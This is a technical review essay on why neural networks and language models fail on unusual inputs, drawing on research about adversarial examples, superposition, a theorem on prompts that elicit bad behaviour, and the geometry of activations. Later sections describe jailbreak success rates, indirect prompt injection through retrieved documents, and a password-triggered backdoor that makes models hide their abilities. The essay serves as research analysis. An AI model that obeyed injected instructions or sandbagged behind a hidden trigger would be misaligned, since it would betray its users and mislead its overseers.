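Not all classifiers behave this way. Hein and colleagues prove that if a network's scores depend on the input's distance to stored training points, it assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU classifier and proves that this class comes to dominate the others as the input moves away from the data.

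The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. As Hein and colleagues note, pixel values lie between fixed bounds, so the theorem doesn't directly apply even to images. It applies even less directly to a transformer, because users cannot multiply an embedding by t. Even if they could, normalisation would undo the multiplication. The Llama models use a form of normalisation that divides an activation x by the square root of the average of its squared entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. If x becomes a thousand times larger, so does the divisor, and the result is the same apart from the effect of a tiny term that prevents division by zero.

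Normalisation puts an upper bound on a transformer's confidence, but the bound is so close to certainty that it has little practical effect. The model normalises its last activation before comparing it with the vocabulary vectors. If the activation has 4,096 entries and the learned constants equal one, its normalised length is √4096 = 64. If the vocabulary vectors have length one, every score lies between −64 and 64, so one token can be up to e¹²⁸, or about 10⁵⁵, times as probable as another.

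The case for caution comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that outputs often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant tends to be close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input:

f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i),

where L is the training loss and the y_i are the correct answers in the training data. For an ordinary classifier, f* is simply the frequency of each label. With ten equally common labels, it is ten per cent for each.

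Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. They measured how strange each set of new inputs was by training a separate small model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the original networks' outputs were to f*. This held for three loss functions. In networks that predict a mean and a spread, the predicted spread grew as the inputs became stranger, so the effect is not just a general shrinking of outputs.

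Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how training shapes the weights. Each layer comes to respond mostly to the few directions that activations from training data share. An activation from a strange input has a smaller component along those directions, so each layer passes on less of it. By the end, the output consists mainly of the networks' biases, which are constants that layers add regardless of the input. In networks trained on digits and small photographs, the biases alone produced an output close to f*. They also prove a version of this for deep ReLU networks without biases in the inner layers, trained in infinitely small steps. When such networks are sufficiently deep and wide, each layer's weights come close to responding to a single direction, and an input whose activation has only a small component along that direction at any one layer produces a small output. The proof doesn't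 show that strange inputs have such activations, which remains a hypothesis that the measurements support.

The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues let the input's norm grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues' theorem keeps the norm at or below one and changes the input's content. The same ReLU classifier could have low confidence on a heavily blurred digit and near-total confidence on the same image with every pixel value multiplied by a thousand.

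Kang and colleagues also found exceptions at ordinary sizes. When they altered digits to fool a classifier, its outputs moved further from f* and its activations grew, presumably because the search had found inputs that match the weights unusually well. Random speckle on photographs of faces had a similar effect on a network that estimates age, which predicted higher ages as the speckle increased. Kang and colleagues suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Outputs are therefore more likely to drift towards a constant when an input lacks the patterns a network responds to than when it has them in excess. This tendency does not protect against an attacker who searches for those patterns.

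The evidence from text is weak. The only text experiment used DistilBERT, a small transformer, to classify Amazon reviews. Kang and colleagues kept only new reviews that the model had misclassified, to increase the difference from the training data. Models are usually less certain about cases they get wrong, so this selection may explain some of the movement towards f*.

The explanation may also need changing for large language models. Llama models have no bias terms, so any constant contribution would have to come from something else that prompts share, such as the special token at the start. The explanation does hold with normalisation, at least in small image networks, where Kang and colleagues saw the same trends with and without it.

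If a language model drifts towards a constant, the result isn't necessarily safe. For next-token prediction, f* is the frequency of each token in the training text, so it favours common tokens such as commas and "the". Riché's conjecture that uninformative inputs lead to a baseline response describes the same pattern, but whether an assistant's baseline is a refusal depends on its post-training.

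Kang and colleagues use a classifier that can abstain to show how much the training goal matters. The classifier receives a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same label gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant guess is to abstain. Networks trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became less like the training data. Standard classifiers, which lack this default, almost never abstained.

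### Small changes that add up

An attacker can make a network fail with inputs close to the data. In image classification, an adversarial example is an ordinary picture altered so slightly that people may not notice, but enough that a network gives it the wrong label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain this by showing how many small changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output.

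Consider a score w · x, where x has n entries. Change each entry by ε, upwards where the matching weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then raises the score, and the total rise is

ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of a weight. The largest change to any pixel is still ε, but the effect grows with the number of pixels.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries. Suppose m is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the value Goodfellow and colleagues use for the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The score rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical effect is smaller by a factor of about √n, or 388, so the score moves by only about 0.03. This is why an image can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to a chosen change of the same size.

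Goodfellow and colleagues computed how a deep network's loss responds to a small change in each pixel, then moved every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. They tested this on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Training the same kind of network on images altered this way reduced the error rate to 17.9 per cent, while training with random changes of the same size left it at 86.2 per cent.

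The sum is exact for a linear model but only approximate for a deep network. The attack works, but this explanation of it assumes that a network is linear around an ordinary input, which is false as stated. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that the original and altered images lay in different linear regions, and that the network was more non-linear along the attack's direction than along random ones.

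An attacker who can only choose a transformer's input tokens has far less freedom than one who can choose its embeddings directly. Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary offers about 17 bits of choice per token, but each embedding has 4,096 entries, so the attacker can't freely choose the sign of every entry. For a rough comparison, suppose that embeddings are random vectors and that some score depends linearly on them. The best of the 128,256 tokens would raise the score by about 4.4 standard deviations, compared with 64 for the best possible vector of the same norm.

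The effect can still add up over positions in the prompt. Twenty tokens chosen this way would raise the score by 88, whereas the total for twenty random tokens would typically be within 4.5 of zero. Real embeddings aren't random and transformers aren't linear, so these numbers are a poor guide to any actual model. They do show why the argument is weaker for tokens but still applies. Adding tokens to a prompt can increase the effect, somewhat as adding pixels to an image does.

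### Interference between features

A similar sum can arise inside a network when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary data if only a few features are active at once, and the network can learn to ignore small values.

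Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit this interference. Suppose a target feature's direction has a dot product of 1/64 with the directions of many other features, a typical overlap for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Raising a thousand of the others by 0.1 each adds 1,000 × 0.1 × 1/64, or about 1.6, to the target. With random signs, the effect would usually be about 0.05. An attacker could repeat this at each layer, with the errors from one layer entering the next.

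Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy models that compress 100 inputs into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such a model stores more features when fewer inputs are active at once, so they could control the amount of superposition by changing how often inputs were active. They trained 30 models and measured how much damage a change one-tenth the length of the input could do. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition but dipped when features were arranged in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition.

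In the reverse experiment, training the toy models on attacked inputs reduced superposition. Models trained without attacked inputs had about twice as much interference between features.

The evidence from a real network, the image classifier ResNet18, is less direct because nobody can count its true features or set its level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the network that had been hardened against attacks to different degrees. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but reconstruction accuracy is still an indirect measure of superposition. The experiment also tests only whether robustness affects superposition, not whether superposition causes vulnerability.

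*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported the link in toy models, but made only tentative claims about how much of the problem the link explains in practice. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) develops a similar explanation using synthetic models and public datasets.

This theory may suit language models better than the one about pixels, because it concerns activations and doesn't depend on the type of input. The sparse autoencoder for Llama described earlier had sixteen times as many features as an activation has entries, which assumes heavy superposition. But an attacker who controls only the text must find tokens that activate the right thousand features together, and the theory doesn't show that such tokens exist.

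### Errors that random tests miss

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) presents a case where adversarial examples cannot be explained by inputs leaving the data manifold, the explanation some researchers give. The data were random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a network had to tell which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere.

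Next they searched for errors by starting from a random point and moving it in small steps that increased the network's loss, rescaling it after each step so that it stayed on its sphere. On the inner sphere, the nearest errors were on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. Every error was a possible data point with a correct label, so none was off the manifold.

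Gilmer and colleagues prove that rare errors must be close to most points on a high-dimensional sphere. If a model gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ.

The proof uses the fact that errors covering a fixed area of a sphere are farthest from the rest of the sphere when they form a round cap at one pole. In high dimension, nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator, because the height of a random point above the equator has a standard deviation of only 1/√n. Even a cap with a tiny area must therefore reach almost to the equator, where most points are.

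In 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10 when the error rate is one per cent. The limit rises to about 0.23 when the error rate is one in ten million, so making errors a hundred thousand times rarer only slightly more than doubles it.

Gilmer and colleagues also studied a simpler network that could solve the task perfectly. Its boundary between the spheres was an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, all of which had to lie between 1/1.3² and 1 for the network to make no errors. It learned a perfect boundary from unlimited fresh data, but with a million training points most of the coefficients were wrong. The estimated error rate was still 10⁻¹¹ or lower, because errors in different dimensions cancelled for a typical point. Training minimises the average loss, which such rare failures barely affect. Even when they started the network from a perfect boundary,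 further training lowered this loss and introduced errors.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a different method that classifies the same spheres almost perfectly, even under attack. It uses the distances between pairs of points, which are nearly all about 1.41 when both points are on the inner sphere and larger otherwise.

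*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that if a class of points takes up enough of a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all its members lie close to the class boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gives related bounds for other distributions, including the normal distribution.

Geometry constrains real images less than it constrains the spheres. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained one per cent of images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. An actual network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so geometry alone doesn't force that network's errors to be so close.

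A counterpart for tokens follows from a standard result, McDiarmid's inequality, if we measure distance by the number of tokens changed. Suppose that a model misbehaves on a fraction μ of all strings of n tokens. The average number of changes needed to turn a random string into a bad one is then at most

√(n ln(1/μ) / 2).

For strings of 100 tokens and μ = 10⁻⁷, this is about 28 changes. For 1,000 tokens it is about 90, or nine per cent of the string. The bound holds for any model, but it is much less alarming than the result for spheres. The inequality requires independent tokens, so the bound concerns random gibberish, and a reader would notice 28 changed words in a paragraph. The bound also gives an attacker no way to find the changes. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiment, the search could take small steps that lowered or raised the loss, whereas a search over tokens has to jump from one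 token to another.

### A theorem about prompts that bring out hidden behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a result about language models themselves. It doesn't depend on architecture, because it treats a model purely as a probability distribution over text. They suppose that this distribution is a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

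P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s).

Here s is a sequence of sentences, and α, which may be extremely small, is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. One could think of the parts as the kinds of source the model learned from.

A prompt changes the relative weights of the two parts. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad part after a prompt s are α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s). An attacker therefore needs text that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and can get it by sampling from P₋. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence sampled this way raises the log odds by more than some β on average, however long the prompt already is.

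Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 5, so each sentence multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. The bad part then has a weight of 33 per cent after four sentences and 99 per cent after five.

To state the theorem, they score the behaviour in each sentence from −1 to +1 and assume that the bad part's average score is at most some negative number γ. A prompt then exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

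(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

With the numbers above and ε = 0.01, this comes to 5.3, which rounds up to six sentences. If post-training makes α a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only 1.4 more sentences.

Common protections force an attacker to write a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. If the developer puts instructions to behave well at the start, the length the attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker must write more to outweigh them. If the developer generates k responses and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs ln(k)/β extra sentences, which is 1.4 for a thousand responses when β is 5.

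Wolf and colleagues summarise the result as applying to any behaviour that a model has a finite probability of showing, but the theorem requires much more than that. A language model gives every token string a positive probability, including harmful sentences, but this doesn't mean that there is a bad part of the kind the theorem needs.

A model that writes a harmful sentence with probability one in a billion at each step, regardless of what came before, shows the behaviour, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply because the model has no component that consistently behaves badly. Ten harmful sentences in a row have a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰, and longer runs are even less likely, so no fixed weight α above zero is small enough for every length.

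The bad part must also behave badly on average after every possible prompt, including one full of polite refusals. This is a strong condition, because much human writing that begins with bad behaviour ends with a change of heart, and a part of the model that had learned from such text would not meet it.

Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 13B Chat to test how closely real models follow the theory. They had no way to extract a bad part from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly as a stand-in. For a behaviour they call agreeableness, they estimated β at about 20. They then gave the original chat model prompts sampled from the bad copy. As the prompts grew longer, the chat model's predictions converged on those of the bad copy and its responses became worse. From their fit, they estimated the turning point at about three sentences, close to the prompt length that worked in the experiment.

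This supports the mechanism, but the tests used a model from 2023 and covered only disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. They don't show whether dangerous instructions, which post-training suppresses much more heavily, would come out in the same way.

In the same experiments, the estimated β was about five times smaller for the model before post-training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. The second effect would partly offset the first, because shorter prompts would then be enough to bring out the bad behaviour.

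Prompts of this kind are ordinary, fluent text that is improbable for the well-behaved part but typical of the bad one. They work because the model adapts to its context in an orderly way. The theorem therefore does not support the idea that models are dangerous because they are unpredictable on gibberish.

Chat models also separate the user's words from their own, so the assumption about β may not hold for them. A well-behaved assistant must deal with hostile users, so a good part that has learned from such conversations can give hostile messages a high probability and still refuse. Those messages would then be hardly more probable under P₋ than under P₊, β would be close to zero, and the required prompt could be too long for the model's context. How far the theorem applies to a chat model therefore depends on how strongly hostile text in the user's turn affects what the model predicts for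 its own turn.

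## Measurements of the space of embeddings and activations

Researchers have little theory to predict what a trained transformer computes on unusual input, but they can run open models and examine the vectors. They have asked whether the vectors for ordinary text occupy a recognisable region of latent space and whether those for unusual input fall outside it.

Whether a string can leave the region that ordinary text occupies depends on which part of the model is measured. At the input, no string can, because even gibberish consists of embeddings from the same table of V vectors. Gibberish differs from a sentence only in which embeddings it combines, so any unusual vectors must appear later, once the layers have mixed information from several positions.

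### A test for smoothness in the token embeddings

The embeddings still matter because all later computation starts from them. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether the embeddings of four open models lie on a manifold. For each token, they counted how many others lie within a distance r of it and examined how the count grows with r. On a flat sheet of evenly spread points, doubling r captures four times as many. In a solid block, it captures eight times as many. In d dimensions the count grows as r^d, so

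log(count) = d log r + constant.

A graph of log(count) against log r is then a straight line whose slope is the dimension. For the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope is about 53.

A bend in the line means that the dimension changes with distance from the token, which shouldn't happen on a gently curved manifold. Robinson and colleagues reject the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes there, at a significance threshold of one in a thousand. They also test a looser "fibre bundle" hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall with distance but not to rise. A cable fits this hypothesis because it looks three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away. A thin wire attached to a sheet violates it, because a ball growing around a point on the wire eventually reaches the sheet, and the slope rises.

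| Model | Tokens tested | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Tokens that fail the looser test (small / larger distances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 |

A manifold must be smooth everywhere, so one genuine exception is enough to reject the manifold hypothesis. But only about one token in a thousand failed in each model, which is close to the number of false alarms we should expect from testing every token once at this threshold (50 for GPT-2 and Pythia, 32 for the other two). Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. Even without that correction, the smallest p-value for each model, at most 3 × 10⁻⁷, would be hard to attribute to chance. The conclusion therefore probably holds, though some of the individual tokens may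 be false alarms.

The test rules out only gently curved manifolds. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it bends sharply enough, so the hypothesis means little without a limit on curvature. Robinson and colleagues estimated a suitable limit by inspecting the graphs for a random sample of tokens.

The estimates of dimension are less reliable than the conclusion. For Llemma, a model trained for mathematics, the median dimension at small distances was estimated at 4,096, the full length of the vector. In an earlier paper, *The structure of the token space for large language models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) had estimated it at between 10 and 11 for tokens without digits. They left out the nearest hundred or so neighbours of the tokens they plotted because these were all equally far away, possibly from rounding in the stored numbers. Many equidistant neighbours make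 the graph vertical, which could explain the figure of 4,096.

### From irregular embeddings to unstable answers

Robinson, Dey and Chiang argue that prompts containing irregular tokens are likely to get unstable answers. They first prove that lengthening a prompt doesn't reliably remove irregularities from the space of possible prompts. A second theorem gives conditions for the irregularities to reach the output. Suppose that the embeddings lie inside some larger smooth manifold of dimension d, that each embedding has ℓ entries and that the prompt has w tokens. If someone collects m output tokens, with

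2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w,

then a generic transformer, which roughly means almost any transformer, reproduces the space of prompts in its outputs without tearing or merging any part of it. For Mistral, d is about 48, and w and ℓ are both 4,096, so 97 output tokens are enough. GPT-2 and Llemma meet the condition only with the lower estimates of d from larger distances.

A junction or sharp point in the input space therefore remains in the output space, but this doesn't make the answers unstable. If a rubber sheet with an X drawn on it is stretched to twice its size, the X still has the crossing that prevents it from being a manifold. But two points that were a millimetre apart are now only two millimetres apart, whether or not they are near the crossing. The theorem describes a map that is continuous in both directions, so a small enough change to the input makes only a small change to the output. It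 gives no bound on how small the input change must be, at either irregular or smooth points.

Users can only swap whole tokens, and each swap jumps away from the original point in the space, so a theorem about the shape of the space around that point is little help in predicting what happens next.

Robinson and colleagues also predict that answers to a repeated query will vary widely. The same prompt always gives the same probabilities, apart from rounding errors, so how much the answers vary depends on how widely those probabilities are spread, which the theorem doesn't address.

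In the 2024 paper, Robinson, Dey and Sweet similarly infer unstable behaviour from abrupt changes in dimension, because transformers are continuous functions. But they also use continuity to argue that GPT-2 is bad at arithmetic because it treats its number tokens, whose embeddings are close together, as nearly interchangeable. This second argument assumes stability, meaning that similar inputs get similar outputs.

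Neither paper measures how stable any model's answers are. A direct test would compare prompts that contain irregular tokens with matched prompts that don't. The 2025 paper leaves such experiments to future work.

Even if the prediction were right, it would apply to ordinary text. The tokens that failed the looser test include "affect" and "monitor", which can each be a noun or a verb, and Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings cause some of the irregularities. These words appear in training data and are not improbable, so irregular geometry at the input is not a sign that a string is off-distribution.

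### Smoothness in deeper layers

Mabrok (2026) proposes in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* that activations become smooth after the first layer, even though the embeddings aren't. Mabrok ran six small models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages and collected about 1,800 activations per layer.

One of the methods estimates dimension from each activation's two nearest neighbours. If μ_i is the distance from activation i to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest, the estimated dimension for n activations is

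k = n / Σ log μ_i.

A point's second-nearest neighbour is often much further away than its nearest in one dimension, but typically only about five per cent further in 20 dimensions. The number of dimensions estimated from these distances peaked at between 19 and 22 in the middle layers of every model. The activations had between 768 and 2,048 entries, so ordinary text seems to vary in only one to three per cent of the available dimensions.

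This is evidence that ordinary text occupies a small part of latent space, but not that this part is a smooth manifold. The formula gives a dimension for any cloud of points. For points scattered along the two strokes of an X, it would give a value close to one, although an X isn't a manifold. Mabrok also reports very low curvature, but 1,800 points in 20 dimensions are as sparse as a grid with fewer than one and a half points along each axis, so the sample could easily miss folds between points. None of the four experiments uses a test that could reject the manifold hypothesis, as Robinson and colleagues' test can.

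Mabrok uses the theory to predict that, for small ε, the share of activations whose two highest next-token scores differ by less than ε is proportional to ε. All six models fit this prediction closely. But almost any quantity whose values are spread smoothly near zero would show the same pattern, so the fit is weak evidence for a manifold.

The margins between the two highest token scores offer a simpler explanation of why answers change with wording. At 40 to 51 per cent of positions in ordinary text, these scores were less than 0.5 apart, so the most probable token was at most 1.65 times as probable as the next. A small change to the activation could reverse their order even if the space had no irregularities.

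The formal hypothesis covers activations from all possible token strings, including gibberish. Taken literally, it means that even odd inputs always produce activations on the manifold. The Wikipedia passages cannot be used to test this because they contain hardly any odd inputs.

### Extra features in text with typos

Suresh and colleagues tested odd inputs directly. They trained a toy model with 25 million parameters on typo-free stories, and it read text one character at a time. This is an important control because a typo in "garden" can make an ordinary tokeniser split the word into several unfamiliar pieces, whereas this model always received six characters.

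They made typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key or changing capitals, so the length of the text stayed the same. For 50 stories and 50 random patterns of typos, they counted how many different autoencoder features became active at least once in a story. The count rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words, up to the increase of nearly 30 per cent reported earlier. In this controlled setting, odd inputs produce recognisably different activations.

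Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious, implying that they represent concepts that aren't in the text. The count alone doesn't support this. Some of the extra features could help the model process the typos, by representing the misspelling itself or the several readings a garbled word may have.

The autoencoder could also be responsible for some of the increase. It was trained on activations from the same clean stories, so it might use more features for a typo simply because it was never trained to represent typos with few. Training a second autoencoder on activations from misspelt stories would help to separate the effect of the autoencoder's training data from the effect of the model's.

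The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B came from the company Goodfire, which had trained it on a million chatbot conversations, not on Llama's own training data. Text that is ordinary for Llama but rare in chats could therefore appear unusual when measured with the autoencoder. Llama's tokeniser also splits many misspelt words into more tokens, so a feature has more positions at which it can become active. The character-level control doesn't carry over to this model.

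An earlier paper from the same group, *From Noise to Narrative* (2025), takes up the more extreme case of features that pure noise activates.

### What the energy score measures

The combined score mentioned earlier, which Suresh and colleagues call the energy score, is

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ_i z_i log((1 − p_i)/p_i).

The first term is the reconstruction error for an activation x, divided by s, the median error on the autoencoder's training data. An activation whose error is three times the median contributes 3. The second term sums the strengths z_i of the active features, each weighted according to p_i, the fraction of training examples on which feature i was active. A feature active on one example in a thousand has a weight of 6.9, and one active on one in ten has a weight of 2.2. A feature active on half the examples has a weight of zero, and more common features lower the score.

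The two terms do not seem to contribute equally, although Suresh and colleagues say that the scaling puts them on a similar footing. As the formula is written, the first term is about 1 for a typical training example, while the mean score for clean stories was 527.9. Almost all of that must come from the second term, so the score mainly measures how strongly rare features fire.

With typos in half the words of a story, the mean score rose to 568.7. Correctly spelt Shakespeare scored higher still, at 600.4, and more modern poetry scored 558.0. The model had been trained only on children's stories, so the score evidently responds to distance from the training text, whether or not the input contains errors.

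The energy score also separated misspelt from clean stories better than the two established measures, which are based on distance and entropy. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.82 when a fifth of the words had typos, compared with 0.76 for distance and 0.57 for entropy. When 80 per cent of the words had typos, the figures were 0.999, 0.98 and 0.78. The energy score's correlation with distance rose from close to zero among the mildly misspelt stories to 0.66 at the higher rate, and its correlation with entropy rose to 0.43. Different measures of strangeness may therefore agree more about very odd text than about slightly odd text.

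Further training provides the best evidence that the score reflects something about the model and not only the autoencoder. Suresh and colleagues sorted misspelt stories into ten groups by score and trained a separate copy of the toy model on each. On new misspelt text, the copies trained on stories above the 70th percentile had a loss over three per cent lower than the copy trained on the lowest-scoring tenth. The model apparently had more to learn from high-scoring stories. The gain was minimal for Llama, whose pre-training data probably contained many typos.

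### Typos and wrong answers

Suresh and colleagues put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, to see whether typos affect performance as well as activations. They left numerals alone because changing a digit could make a question impossible to answer.

Accuracy fell in every model tested. With typos in 5 per cent of words, Llama's accuracy fell by the 15.7 points reported earlier. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 82.1 to 74.9 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that reasons at length before answering, fell from 91.3 to 86.5 per cent, so its error rate rose by more than half. Its written reasoning suggested that it usually detected the typos. None of these models is among the strongest available now, so the drop may be a different size in current systems.

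Part of the drop may be due to memorisation. MMLU questions are widely available online, and a typo could stop a model from recognising a question it has seen before. Suresh and colleagues repeated the experiment on MMLU-CF, a version designed to avoid questions from training data. On this version, Llama's score fell only from 53.7 to 46.3 per cent, even with typos in 75 per cent of words. GPT-4o mini lost 5.8 points at that rate, compared with 13.3 points on the original test. Llama's feature count rose by up to 10.2 per cent.

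These smaller losses are probably a better guide to how typos affect understanding. A seven-point loss when three-quarters of the words contain errors is real, but it shows the model degrading gradually rather than becoming unpredictable.

The relation between extra features and failure is similarly modest in the jailbreak results. Suresh and colleagues sent Llama 9,938 prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset and used another language model to judge the responses. Llama complied with 4,571 of them. Successful jailbreaks activated more features at the end of the prompt, but their feature counts overlapped heavily with those of failed attempts. A classifier that used only the number of extra features classified 67.8 per cent of prompts correctly, compared with about half for guessing.

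Both groups in this comparison consist of jailbreaks, with no ordinary prompts. The comparison may help explain which jailbreaks work, but it can't show that successful ones lie outside the region of ordinary text.

### The shape of a cloud of activations

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) record the activation at the last token of each of many prompts. They treat these activations together as a cloud of points and describe its shape using persistent homology.

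The technique joins any two points within a distance ε of each other and fills in a triangle wherever three points are all joined. As ε grows, it records the values at which separate pieces merge and at which each loop appears and disappears. For example, four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 start as four separate pieces. At ε = 1 the sides appear, joining the pieces into a loop. At about 1.41 the diagonals appear, and triangles fill the loop. Pieces merge at larger values of ε when the cloud of points is widely spread, and a cloud with many small gaps has many loops that each last for only a short range of ε.

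The main experiment concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that a model reads while working for someone else. Fay and colleagues used a dataset of more than 62,000 examples, each pairing a user's request with a retrieved text. In poisoned examples, the text contains a second task taken from collections of safety and security tests. They analysed six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

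In all six, the poisoned prompts formed a more spread-out cloud than the clean ones. They usually had fewer loops, which appeared at larger distances and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this topological compression, a slightly misleading name because the points move apart while the pattern becomes simpler. The exceptions were the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where the difference in the number of loops had no consistent direction across layers, and Phi-3 mini and Mixtral, where one of the loop measurements reversed at layer 32.

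The second attack was a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. Fay and colleagues fine-tuned only two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, to hide their abilities unless a prompt contained a password. They compared activations with and without the password and reported the same kind of change in shape.

Summaries of the shapes separated clean from poisoned data perfectly in every model, but each item classified was a cloud of 4,096 prompts, so this doesn't show that the method can detect a single attack. For each layer, Fay and colleagues drew 64 clouds from each class, which makes about 262,000 draws per class from a dataset far smaller than that. The clouds used for testing must therefore have shared many prompts with those used for training. Simple linear classifiers could separate individual prompts almost perfectly from layer 8 of Mistral onwards, so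 the two classes clearly differ, and persistent homology contributes a description of that difference.

The cause of the difference is less clear. Poisoned prompts contain two tasks and often concern harmful subjects, while clean prompts have only the user's task. Either feature could change the shape of the cloud without putting the model in an abnormal state. Adding harmless second tasks to the clean prompts would help isolate the effect of the attack.

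Another measurement by Fay and colleagues suggests that unusual geometry is not closely related to failure. They measured how widely each activation's nearest neighbours spread in different directions, and grouped the attacks by outcome. In the middle layers, the spread was larger than for clean prompts both when the model carried out the injected task and when it correctly ignored the task. When the model explicitly refused the task, the spread was small.

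### Why one study finds more structure and the other less

Suresh and colleagues find more active features in odd inputs, while Fay and colleagues find a simpler shape. These results are compatible because the feature count describes individual prompts, whereas the loops describe how thousands of prompts are arranged relative to one another. Prompts could each have more active features and still form a cloud with fewer loops.

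Extra features might produce the spread that Fay and colleagues observed. Suppose each odd prompt adds a vector of length a to its activation, and these vectors are at right angles to each other and to everything else. The squared distance between any two activations then grows by 2a², so the whole cloud expands and its pieces merge later. This wouldn't explain why there are fewer loops, and it fails if all the attacks add the same features, because the cloud would then shift without spreading.

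The two studies also used different inputs. Suresh and colleagues compared clean text with misspelt text, and successful jailbreaks with unsuccessful ones. Fay and colleagues compared prompts with and without injected tasks or passwords, most of them presumably in fluent English. There is no reason to expect all of these differences to affect activations in the same way.

Fay and colleagues also measured single prompts, and the results were less simple. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they plotted every entry of the activation as a point, with its values in the two layers as coordinates. They measured the loops in these plots for 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts. In Mistral 7B, the pattern for clean prompts started out more complex and became simpler in deeper layers, while the pattern for poisoned prompts did the opposite. The two diverged sharply around layer 12 of 32. Both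 studies therefore find more complexity in the unusual inputs for individual prompts in the deeper layers, where Suresh and colleagues counted Llama's features. The measures are too different for this to count as a replication, but their results don't contradict each other.

### Whether unusual activations cause failure

Typos increase the number of active features and reduce accuracy, but the extra features may not cause the drop in accuracy. Accuracy could fall because misspelt words are harder to recognise, and the extra features could be a harmless by-product.

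Suresh and colleagues came closest to testing this, by training Llama to reduce the difference. They added small trainable components to the attention parts of the layers before layer 19, and trained them to move the features of successful jailbreaks towards the average for unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new prompts from the same collection, Llama's rate of compliance fell from 46 to 7 per cent. The model did not simply refuse everything, since its MMLU score hardly changed and its refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones went from 3.5 to 3.0 per cent.

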